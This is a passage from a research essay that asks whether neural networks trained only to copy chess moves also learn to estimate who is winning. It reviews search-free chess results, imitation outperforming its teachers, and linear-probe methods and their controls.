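
and s′ is the position after move a.

Averaged over the expert's own choices, position A is worth about 0.87 to the expert and position B about 0.47. For the opponent, who moves just before, entering A is therefore worth 0.13 and entering B 0.53. If the opponent follows the same rule with T = 0.1, and its only alternative in each case is worth 0.50, it enters A about 2% of the time and B about 57% of the time. So we can tell A from B by the opponent's play one move earlier, even though we can't by the expert's play in the two positions.

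The same reasoning works backwards from the end of the game. If one legal move gives checkmate, its action-value is 1, and the probabilities of the other moves then determine their values. If another move gives stalemate, worth 0.5, the ratio of the two moves' probabilities also determines T. At T = 0.1, the expert should choose checkmate about 148 times as often as stalemate. The values of these positions then determine the values of the positions that lead to them.

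Given a perfect clone of the expert and the rules of chess, anyone could estimate who is winning in a position by having the clone play both sides from there many times and counting the results. This would work even if the expert always plays its top move. A good enough policy therefore contains a value estimate in the sense that someone could work it out, much as the rules of chess contain the answer to every chess problem. This doesn't show that the network computes that estimate when it chooses a move.

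Behavioural cloning does not require the network to value successive positions consistently. The loss is a sum over separate positions, and no term compares the network's internal score for one position with its score for the next. If these scores contradict each other but still rank the moves correctly, the loss is the same. The network might learn consistent values anyway if they make prediction easier, but that is the compression argument again.

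An example from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates a similar point about training. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward arrives when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward is for the light and not for pressing the button. But a system whose goal is to press the button behaves the same as one whose goal is to light the lamp, so training based only on behaviour can't favour either goal, even though the data is enough to tell the goals apart.

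### When knowing the score helps

So far the expert's choices have depended only on the differences between moves, but human players' choices often also depend on who is winning. Players are often advised to exchange pieces when ahead, because fewer pieces give the opponent fewer chances, and to complicate the game when behind. If a player follows this advice, knowing who is winning helps to predict their next move.

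Suppose the second move in each position exchanges queens, and that our expert treats an exchange as worth an extra 0.10 when it is well ahead. In position A the first two moves now look equally good, and the expert plays each about 49.8% of the time. In position B the expert still exchanges queens 26.8% of the time. A network that couldn't tell the two positions apart would do best by predicting the average, which would raise its cloning loss by roughly 0.03 per move. That is small next to the average loss of about 0.66 that even a perfect predictor would have here, but over millions of games training would still push the network to reduce it.

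This suggests that estimating who is winning helps a network predict human moves more than it helps one predict Stockfish's top move, which is the move with the best score, whoever is ahead. But even a rough estimate, such as a count of material, would often be enough to predict that a player will exchange queens. Finding only this count with a probe would be weak evidence that the network had learned what the expert wants.

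### Is the value easier to learn than the moves?

The compression argument assumes that an expert's goals are simpler than its behavior. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) shows that this can be true. An expert may choose between equally good moves for reasons unrelated to the result. A learner has to represent those reasons to copy the expert's policy, but not to represent the value of each move. The paper constructs a family of problems in which the expert's actions depend on a large amount of irrelevant detail. Any set of policies guaranteed to include the expert's must be exponentially large, while a simple two-dimensional family of value functions is enough for every expert in these problems.

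Their algorithm, OVI, uses this. The learner acts, queries the expert for what it would have done in the situations that come up, and uses the answers to find a value function and a matching policy. In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the learners' layers ranged from 64 neurons down to 2. Behavioural cloning did well with 64 but got worse as the learners shrank, while OVI did well even with the smallest networks. In a separate artificial problem, OVI came to match the expert's results without getting any closer to the expert's sequence of actions.

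This only works if the learner can question the expert, and a cloning network gets only a fixed set of examples. Viano and colleagues prove that, for some problems, the number of demonstrations such a learner needs grows with the number of possible states, even if it knows that the expert's value function is one of two candidates. In another construction, with only three states, a learner that chooses actions purely by their estimated values never matches the expert, however many demonstrations it sees. It can't tell apart two actions with equal values, so it sometimes takes the one that the expert avoids and ends up in a state that no demonstration covers.

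These are worst-case results about what a learner must be able to represent, so they don't establish what a trained network does represent. Still, they weaken the inference from "the value is simpler" to "the clone will learn the value". The cloning loss rewards a network for predicting which of two equally good moves Stockfish prefers, and a value function doesn't contain that information. A clone might do best with a rough value estimate plus many specific patterns in Stockfish's move choices.

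Knowing the reward isn't enough either. Viano and colleagues prove that even if a learner knows exactly which states are rewarding, it may need a lot of experience to find out which actions lead to them. They assume the learner doesn't know how actions change the environment, so the proof doesn't apply to a program that has the rules of chess. But it illustrates why a network that had learned only that checkmate is good would predict a grandmaster's moves poorly.

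### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

*General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a theorem that may seem to imply that the answer is yes. It concerns agents that receive a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. If the agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to a certain length, one can reconstruct how actions change the environment from the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction gets more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

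In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, which are roughly to make an action lead to a particular result at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely, so we can work out the probability of the result from the value of k at which the agent switches. Richens and colleagues prove that these probabilities can't be recovered this way from agents that can handle only one-step goals.

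A chess clone doesn't meet these conditions. It has at most one fixed goal and no input for setting another, so nobody can offer it the choices that the proof requires. Maia takes a rating as input, but this sets the skill level of the player it imitates, not a goal. Chess also violates the condition that every state be reachable from every other, because captured pieces don't come back and pawns can't move backward.

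Even if an agent did qualify, the theorem would recover a model of what its actions lead to, which in chess means how the pieces move and how opponents tend to reply. The experimenter supplies the goal. Because the reconstruction uses only the agent's choices, it would work just as well on an enormous lookup table that listed the right action for every goal.

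## How well can a network play from copying alone?

The best-known result in search-free chess comes from an action-value network, which learned to predict Stockfish's win percentage for each legal move and never had to predict what anyone played. It was the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, with 270 million parameters, and it reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games (a few minutes per player) against humans on Lichess. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins by correcting the misreading that the network learned to play by imitating strong players' games.

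### A network that rates every move

The network's training data came from 10 million human games, which contained about 530 million different positions with roughly 30 legal moves in each. Stockfish rated every move, producing 15.3 billion examples and using the equivalent of 24 years of computing on a single machine. Most legal moves are bad, so the network learned the value of a huge number of moves that no expert would play.

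The program runs the network once for each legal move. Each time, the network spreads its probability over 128 bins between 0% and 100%, and the average is the move's score.

The largest network found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data. Stockfish, with the same thinking time it had for labelling the data, solved 99.8%. The network was rated 2299 against other programs on Lichess, about 400 points below Stockfish's 2713, even though it had 15 billion of Stockfish's judgements to learn from.

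### Copying moves compared with rating them

To test move-copying separately, Ruoss and colleagues trained three smaller networks, each with 9 million parameters, on positions from the same 1 million games. They changed only what each network had to predict. The ratings in this table are relative to the move-copying network.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
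|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Much of the action-value network's lead came from having more data. The same games provided 1.6 billion examples for it, because each legal move counts as one, but only about 55 million for each of the other two networks. When all three were trained on 40 million examples, the action-value network was no better than the state-value network. The cloning network was still about 250 to 265 points weaker than either, so it would score a little under 20% against them.

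The cloning network matched Stockfish's best move almost as often as the state-value network did, yet it solved far fewer puzzles. Small differences in accuracy matter more in puzzles, because one wrong move fails the whole puzzle. But the cloning network also seems to miss the best move more often in positions where missing it does a lot of damage. This may be because the cloning loss doesn't depend on how bad a wrong move is.

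Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the best-move label contains less information. When several moves tie for best, the label is an arbitrary one of them. They suspect that training on a full probability distribution over Stockfish's moves would largely close the gap, but they didn't test this.

The programs also differ in ways unrelated to what their networks learned. The two value networks run about 30 times per move, while the cloning network runs once. The state-value program also uses the rules of chess to set up the position after each legal move, so it looks one move ahead. AlphaZero and Leela give a rough idea of how much this could matter, because the same network can either play the policy head's top move or try every legal move and pick the one with the best value.

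| Network | Policy head's top move | Best value after trying every move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 215 |
| Leela, T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| Leela-CNN | 2096 | 2168 | 72 |
| Leela-CF | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |

The first two rows come from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. The other two come from Monroe and colleagues, who compared an older Leela network with their new Chessformer network, Leela-CF. These policy heads learned from full distributions of visit counts, and their disadvantage is smaller than the 250 points or more in the DeepMind comparison. That fits the suggestion that richer labels would help, though it isn't a clean test because each policy head shares its body with a value head. Still, some of the cloning network's deficit probably comes from running once per turn instead of 30 times.

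Unlike the action-value network, the cloning network learned to choose legal moves. When it could choose any of the 1,968 possible moves, it chose a legal one in 99.5% of ordinary test positions. The action-value network did so in only 0.5%, because its training didn't cover illegal moves.

### Playing better than the people it copies

Much larger networks have since learned from human moves alone. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter transformer on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or higher. The network learned to predict moves, with a small penalty for illegal ones, and was given no game results or engine scores. It scored 28% against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, which implies a rating of 1837. In 200-game matches, it was about 100 points stronger than Maia-2 and 166 points stronger than a version of Chess-GPT. Maia-2 did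 learn from game results, but it is roughly a ninth of the size. Badanin's network reached a rating of about 1700 within the first 5% of its training and improved slowly after that.

Stockfish's scale isn't the same as Lichess's, so these numbers don't tell us whether the network outplays the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set out to answer that question. They trained three 50-million-parameter networks on transcripts of Lichess games. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300 and the third from players up to 1500. The researchers then varied the *sampling temperature* τ, which adjusts a network's probabilities before it picks a move:

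P_τ(a | s) = P(a | s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b P(b | s)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. As τ approaches 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

Suppose that in a given position each player has a 40% chance of finding the best move and a 6% chance of making each of ten different mistakes. A perfect clone sampled at temperature τ = 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5, the best move has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the ten mistakes have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, so the clone plays the best move 82% of the time. Near τ = 0, it always plays the best move. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because it is the most common choice, even though most players would have made a mistake.

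At τ = 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified model at τ = 1, a perfect clone can't beat its best expert. Its moves are a random mixture of the experts' moves, so its average result is the average of theirs.

The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. For the network trained on games by players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by much more in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

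The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of them would take a pawn that leads to a trap, a network at low temperature will take it every time. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in that group's moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way.

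None of this requires the network to have an aim. Each player was trying to win, and the players' good moves agree with each other more often than their errors do. A plain table of how often people played each move would benefit from the same vote in any position that came up often enough. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the effect as "just denoising of errors". (Their networks weren't perfectly pure imitators, because the transcripts ended with the result of the game and the networks learned to predict that text too.)

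*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways an imitator can outperform the experts it copies. If experts mostly produce data in their own specialities, the imitator can learn each speciality from the people who are good at it. It can also combine pieces of knowledge that no single expert has put together. A chess network that combined knowledge this way would be harder to explain as just counting the experts' votes, but it still wouldn't need to represent winning.

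Copying a stronger player more closely doesn't necessarily help either. Further training on games by players rated 2200 or higher raised the rating of Badanin's network to 1890. Badanin then trained that version on the games of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Its accuracy at predicting his moves rose from 54% to about 57%, but its rating fell to 1850. This may be because the network learned Nakamura's preferences without the calculation that makes them work for him.

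### Inferring reasons from moves

In plain cloning, any reasons behind the expert's choices have to emerge inside the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, trained a language model to write reasons down. Most of their experts were poker programs that output how often to fold, call or raise, with no explanation. The student, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote eight possible explanations for the expert's strategy in each situation. The method scores an explanation z of an action y in a situation x by

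Δ = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x),

where the second term is the student's log-probability for the action when it reasons without having seen the answer. If an explanation raises the probability of calling from 20% to 60%, and the expert calls, it scores log 3 ≈ 1.1. An explanation that doesn't make the expert's action any easier to predict scores zero or less, and the method discards it. The student then learns to write the best one or two explanations, followed by the expert's action probabilities. Yang and colleagues ran three rounds of this.

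Plain cloning was good enough in the smallest game, a version of a simplified poker called Leduc Hold'em with 4,032 situations, because the model could memorise the solution. LeAct's advantage appeared when there was too much to memorise or when the test situations were new:

- In a larger version of Leduc, the models trained on half of the card ranks and played with the other half. LeAct's error was 0.72, against 2.11 for cloning. That is a big improvement, but still far worse than its error on familiar cards.
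- In Flop Hold'em, which has about a billion situations, LeAct beat the clone by 60 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 13.
- In a simulated robotics benchmark, on tasks for which the training data had no successful demonstration, LeAct put 58% of the cubes in the right place and the clone managed 40%.

The comparison with cloning isn't quite fair, because LeAct also started from explanations that a stronger language model had written. But another method with the same starting point, which generated its reasoning without first seeing the expert's action, also lost to LeAct in Flop Hold'em. Results also got worse when Yang and colleagues chose explanations at random instead of by score.

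These results give some support to the compression argument, since a model that had learned useful reasons handled new situations better than one that had learned only actions. They don't show that the model recovered the expert's reasons. A poker solver reaches its strategy through repeated numerical adjustments, which don't resemble a written explanation, and LeAct keeps whatever text helps the student predict the action. The results also provide little evidence about what a chess network would do inside a single pass when nobody trains it to explain anything.

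### Is it "grandmaster-level"?

Ruoss and colleagues described the 2895 rating as grandmaster level. To become a grandmaster, a player needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation. The LessWrong post questioned whether the network was that good. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ratings for players of the same skill, and the network had earned its rating against people who chose to challenge a bot and may not be typical players. One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games. The post's author accepted this and updated the post.

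A commenter on the post raised a problem that those results don't resolve. People play better with more time, but a network that doesn't search can't use it. A blitz rating therefore probably overstates how well the network would do against people in a tournament game lasting several hours.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the network's lower rating against programs, 2299: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The strong players they recruited to study the games found that the network usually lost to programs because of a single tactical blunder.

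Playing on matters because the network has trouble finishing games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same score, 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the network can switch between winning plans without completing one. To work around this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish rated all five above 99%. This affected only positions that the network was already winning easily, but the 2895 rating includes some help from a chess engine that uses search.

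The published version by Ruoss and colleagues no longer has "grandmaster" in its title, though the word is still in the abstract. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) use "master" instead, even for a stronger Leela network. They point out that nobody has evaluated any of these networks at classical time controls, where a claim of grandmaster strength would have to be settled. They also criticise *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) for using "grandmaster" in its title. That paper's evidence from human games is a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100. If there were no draws, a player only 200 points stronger would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time.

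The claim looks fairly solid for online blitz and untested for slow chess.

### Search-free play in 2026

DeepMind's network is no longer the strongest. In Monroe and colleagues' 2026 tournament, Leela-CF had a rating of 2374 when it played its policy head's top move, compared with 2299 for the largest DeepMind network, and Leela-CF used about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move. When it used its value head to check every legal move, it reached 2466. An earlier network in the same style, from Monroe in 2024, reached 2347 in one pass. Within weeks of DeepMind's announcement, Leela Chess Zero's developers reported in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) that the policy head of their BT4 network solved more of the hard puzzles than DeepMind's network did.

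So a network can now play at this level by choosing a move without rating each alternative separately. But Leela-CF, like other Leela networks, isn't a pure imitator, because game results also influenced its training. The best pure imitators of human moves are probably much weaker, although the difference is hard to measure because the ratings are on different scales.

Search still helps a lot. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's T82 network was rated 2418 when it compared the values of all legal moves and 2858 when it guided a search of 400 simulations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings from a separate list for full engines, where Stockfish had 3652 points and Leela 3444 in April 2026.

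Puzzle scores are a poor measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned a Leela network on puzzles alone, and it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 rating points. Training on positions with a winning tactic seems to have worsened its play in positions without one.

### Equal strength, different methods

Strong play in new positions shows that a network has learned regularities that hold well beyond its training games, but not what those regularities are. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the largest DeepMind network was rated 2299 and Leela's T82 policy head 2292, a difference well within the margin of error. The DeepMind program compared estimates for every legal move, while Leela's policy head chose in a single pass, a difference in method that can't be inferred from the ratings.

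DeepMind's network and Leela's policy head had different strengths. DeepMind's network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, while Leela's policy head solved 88.6%. A rating combines thousands of decisions into one number, so a player can make up for weak tactics with good judgement in quiet positions.

The same problem applies to a pure imitator such as Badanin's network. With enough data, a network could probably reach a rating of 1837 by estimating who is winning, matching patterns to the moves people usually play, or doing both.

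## Does a network that copies moves also estimate who is winning?

The most direct test is to train a probe to predict the chance of winning from the network's activations. No one seems to have published such a probe for a board-game network trained only on moves. Researchers have probed these networks for the contents of the board, material and tactical patterns, and they have probed other networks that also learned from game results. The closest equivalent for a network trained only to imitate comes from robotics. This work makes it plausible that a network that copies moves carries a rough estimate of who is winning, but it doesn't separate that estimate from information that anyone could read off the board.

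### How to probe for value

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a large set of positions from games that the network didn't train on. A strong engine estimates the chance of winning, v, for the side to move in each position.
2. Run the network on every position and record its activations x at one layer, without changing the network's weights.
3. Using most of the games, fit weights w and a constant b so that the prediction v̂ = w · x + b is close to v. Ridge regression does this by minimising Σ(v − v̂)² + λ‖w‖², where the λ term penalises large weights and so makes it harder for the probe to fit noise.
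4. Test the probe on the remaining games. The split has to be by game, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and usually have similar values.

The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the average value. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Researchers repeat this for every layer.

Engine estimates make better labels than game results because Chess-GPT also encodes the players' skill, which helps predict the result regardless of the position.

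A probe's accuracy also depends on whose chance of winning it predicts. Othello-GPT encodes discs as belonging to the player on the move or the opponent, not as black or white. A chess network might likewise encode v, the chance that the player on the move wins (counting a draw as half a win). White's chance is then v when White is to move and 1 − v when Black is, and no single linear map can produce both. A linear probe for White's chance could therefore fail even if the network encodes the mover's chance perfectly.

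### What else could the probe be reading?

A probe could score well for several reasons even if the network doesn't estimate who is winning. A network with random weights scrambles its input but doesn't destroy it, so a probe can often recover quite a lot from its activations. Researchers should therefore also run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Another comparison fits the probe to the raw board instead of the network's activations. The board is written as 768 zeros and ones (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), so a linear probe gives each kind of piece a fixed number of points for each square it can occupy. Material count is the special case in which a piece is worth the same on every square. In ordinary games the side with more material usually wins, so even this crude probe will predict the winner fairly well.

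The most informative positions are those where material and value favor different sides. Suppose White, to move, has a king on g1, a queen on e2, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b6, rooks on d8 and a4, and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is a rook down, with 17 points against 22, and Lichess's formula for converting engine scores gives a side five pawns behind about a 14% chance of winning. But White has a forced win. White moves the queen to e8 with check, and Black's only legal move is to capture it with the rook from d8. White's rook then recaptures with checkmate, because Black's own pawns trap the king.

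If Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7, the material is the same, but the king can escape to h7, so the sacrifice just loses the queen for a rook. White's chance of winning drops from 100% to somewhere near the 14% estimated from material. A linear probe on the raw board has to change its estimate by the same amount every time a pawn moves from h7 to h6, whatever else is on the board, so the change can't be tiny in most positions and decisive in this one. If a probe on the network's activations gets both positions right, and many others like them, the network must have combined information about where several pieces are.

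A network could fail this test and still have a value estimate, since the estimate might just be shallow. Sandmann and colleagues report a position in which Leela's value head, which was trained on game results, gave the side to move a 1.4% chance of winning before the winning capture and 99.8% after it.

A subtler problem is that a probe may read the network's predicted move rather than an evaluation of the position. A good copy of an expert will predict the queen sacrifice in the position above, and a probe could learn that the network predicts such moves mostly in winning positions. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They trained an image generator to draw the best move on a picture of a chessboard, then probed it for the squares involved in the opponent's reply. The probe had an average precision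 of 47.8%, against 32.1% for the same kind of probe given a description of the board. Adding the correct first move to the description raised the second figure to 40.9%, so information from the move itself accounted for more than half of the network's apparent lead.

A value probe needs the same control. Researchers could also test it on positions with only one legal move, which a cloning network can predict without estimating who is winning. After White's queen check on e8, Black has to capture the queen, which leaves Black 14 points ahead in material but one move from being checkmated. If a probe still classifies Black's position as lost, the network has computed more than its current prediction needs.

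### An encoded board without an aim

A successful board probe isn't enough to show that a network estimates who is winning, because even the version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games encodes the board. When Li and colleagues edited the encoded board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues did the same with linear probes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for the board works even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

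The encoded board brings a crude score with it. Suppose that for each square i a linear probe gives a number close to +1 for the mover's disc, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square:

mᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ.

Adding up all 64 gives the mover's lead in discs:

Σ mᵢ = (Σ wᵢ) · x + Σ bᵢ.

The disc count in Othello is also a linear function of the activations. Whoever has more discs at the end wins, so a probe could read a rough score from a network trained only on aimless games, even if the network never adds up the discs. Material in chess can be computed the same way, by weighting each piece by its point value. Gillin (2026), in *ChessGPT*, trained a small network (not Karvonen's Chess-GPT) on human chess moves and probed it for material balance. The probe's accuracy rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern as that of a probe for piece locations, as expected if the material probe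 is adding up the pieces.

The encoded board also has to be very accurate to support a value estimate, because one misplaced pawn can decide the game, as the move from h7 to h6 did. Chess-GPT's probes get 99.6% of squares right, but if the errors were independent, all 64 squares would be right only 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% of the time. A LessWrong comment titled *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy* makes the same point. The errors may cluster, though, which would make the share of perfect boards higher. Gillin's probes usually reconstructed the whole board correctly but occasionally got much of it wrong.

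The other copy of Othello-GPT was trained on championship games, where an estimate of who is winning could help to predict moves. Comparing value probes on the two copies would be an obvious experiment, especially as a lead in discs midway through an Othello game is a poor guide to the winner. But the championship set was less than a hundredth the size of the random one. Karvonen recounts that Nanda and colleagues' edits to the encoded board worked on the copy trained on random games but had poor results on the championship copy, which he suspected had seen too few games. Edits worked well in Chess-GPT, which had far more games to learn from. When Karvonen erased a piece from its encoded board, the share of its moves that were legal without that piece rose from 41% to 92%. If a value probe did poorly on the championship copy of Othello-GPT, the reason might therefore be only that the network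 represents the board poorly.

Whether a network reads whole games may matter too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello-GPT with a "myopic" one, whose activations at each move are trained to help predict only that move, not later ones. The myopic network encoded the board much less well. It also trained less stably and predicted moves worse, which might explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a network such as Chess-GPT could keep track of who is winning because this helps it predict later moves in the transcript. This explanation would not apply to DeepMind's cloning network, which receives one position at a time.

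### Probes of networks that learned from results

Much of the work on chess concepts concerns AlphaZero-style networks. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to track many human chess concepts through training, recording when each one appeared and in which layers. This shows that a network can acquire such concepts without any human games. It provides little evidence about networks that only copy moves, because AlphaZero also trained to predict game results.

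These networks also show that having a concept and acting on it do not always occur together. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes of an AlphaZero-style Hex agent with tests of whether its play used the same concepts. It found that the agent's tree search discovered concepts before its network learned to encode them.

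Maia-2, which imitates human players of a chosen rating but also learned from game results, can represent a position accurately and still play it badly. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained linear probes for 172 concepts, including threats to pieces and king safety. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating setting. In these positions, Maia-2 found the best move 14% of the time when set below 1200 and 89% of the time at 1800 to 1999.

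Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. At the lowest settings, the network now found the best move in 83% of new positions. The activations had already contained most of the information needed to choose well, but the original final layer hadn't used it. (The researchers selected positions where Maia-2 blunders, so the 14% isn't typical of its play.) A network that imitates weak players could similarly encode that a move loses and still predict it, because those players make such moves.

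### The evidence from networks that only copy

Chess-GPT is the best-studied pure imitator in chess. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) probed it for strategically important properties and ran the same probes on an untrained copy. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. They combine how often the probe is right when it reports a property with the share of real cases it finds.

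| Property | Chess-GPT | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| A piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| The player to move can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Squares that the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| The player to move still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| The player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |

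The most interesting row is the one for forks, which are attacks on two valuable pieces at once. A network needs to know about checks and pins to predict legal moves, but forks don't affect which moves are legal. Chess-GPT therefore seems to have learned something that matters only to players who care about the outcome. But 0.68 is a modest score, and some of it could come from the encoded board, since certain pieces on certain squares make a fork more likely.

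A value probe would also need to be tested on the untrained copy of the network, as the castling row shows. A probe on the untrained network scores 0.89 there because the transcript shows when a player has castled, and the length of the game also helps the probe predict the answer. The transcript marks every capture too, so a probe on an untrained network could probably recover some information about who is ahead in material.

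Gillin's network had 88 million parameters but trained on only about 40,000 games. A probe for material balance had a low error, and this is the closest published result to a value probe of a network trained only to copy chess moves. Probes for tactics did only slightly better than chance. Gillin didn't probe for an engine's evaluation or compare the results with those from an untrained network, so it's hard to say how much the network had learned beyond where the pieces were.

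*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) compared two Go networks, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other an imitator that had learned from 228,000 games and played at a strong amateur level. Using about 9,500 games with comments by human reviewers, the researchers trained probes to predict from each network's activations which Go terms a comment would mention. For each term, they measured how often the probe ranked a position whose comment uses the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

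The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across terms. The imitator scored 0.91 for "pincer", a simple corner pattern. It did much worse on terms closer to who is winning, scoring 0.63 for both "territory" and "alive" and 0.59 for "point", which can mean either a location or the score. The reinforcement-learning network was only 0.02 to 0.04 better on these. The scores are low partly because reviewers don't mention everything they see. But since a network trained to win and a network trained to copy scored nearly the same, these probes probably can't show whether a network has the expert's aim.

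Razlighi and colleagues' image generator, which learned only from the solutions to chess puzzles, gives some behavioural evidence. In one test puzzle, White can capture an undefended rook, but the network instead offers its queen on two successive moves and then gives checkmate. In the 699 test puzzles where the correct first move gave up material, the image generator found that move 48% of the time and a video version 53%, against at most 27% for simple rules and for copying from similar training positions. So the networks weren't just counting material. However, every training position had a winning move, so they could have learned which sacrifices tend to be correct without learning to tell who is winning in an ordinary position.

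The only value probe of pure imitators comes from robotics. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learned to control a robot arm by imitating demonstrations. They recorded 1,400 attempts at household tasks, some of which failed. They gave every moment of a failed attempt a value of 0, and gave the moments of a successful attempt values that rose towards 1 as the robot approached the goal. They then fitted linear probes to predict these values from each network's activations.

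| Source of the activations | R² on tasks seen in training | R² on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (imitates robot actions) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (imitates robot actions) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general image network) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (general image network) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Time elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The 0.76 is weaker evidence that imitators learn to estimate success than it looks on its own, because DINOv2 and CLIP come close without ever having learned to control a robot. Most of the signal seems to be visible in the picture, and imitation adds perhaps 0.05 to 0.09. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the networks also differ in size and in their other training.

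Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step. The Pi0.5 probe identified the higher-value moment in about 92% of pairs. It couldn't have done this from the task or time step alone, though it could have relied on what was visible in the image. They then used the probe to help choose among Pi0.5's own candidate actions, and the success rate on one task, pushing a plate, rose from 27% to 44%. This gain can't be attributed to the probe alone, because the procedure also tried each candidate in a simulator and chose among any that succeeded there.

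### The missing experiment

DeepMind's three small networks are almost ideal for testing this, because Ruoss and colleagues trained them on the same games and varied only what each had to predict. Researchers could fit the same value probe to the cloning network, the state-value network and an untrained copy. The last two would show how well the probe can do on a network trained directly to estimate value and on a network with no training.

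The baselines should include material, a linear probe on the raw board, a small non-linear model of the raw board, and the board combined with the cloning network's move probabilities. The main test should use pairs of positions with equal material and similar move numbers but quite different engine values, because an overall R² would hide performance on these cases. Guessing which position has the higher value would be right half the time. If the cloning network's activations beat every baseline on these pairs and in positions with only one legal move, that would be good evidence that copying moves had taught the network to evaluate positions.

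Showing that the network uses the estimate requires an intervention. The simplest one moves the activations along the probe's own direction:

x′ = x + (Δ / ‖w‖²) w.

Since w · x′ = w · x + Δ, this changes the probe's reading by Δ. For example, Δ = −0.4 changes a reading of 0.7 to 0.3.

Changing the estimate of who is winning shouldn't change the move a good clone of Stockfish plays in most positions, because adding the same amount to the value of every move doesn't change which move is best. The exception is a position where one move leads to a certain draw. The draw is worth 0.5 however well the player is doing, so lowering the estimate should make the network take the draw and raising it should make the network play on. In a network that copies humans, raising the estimate should also make exchanges more likely.

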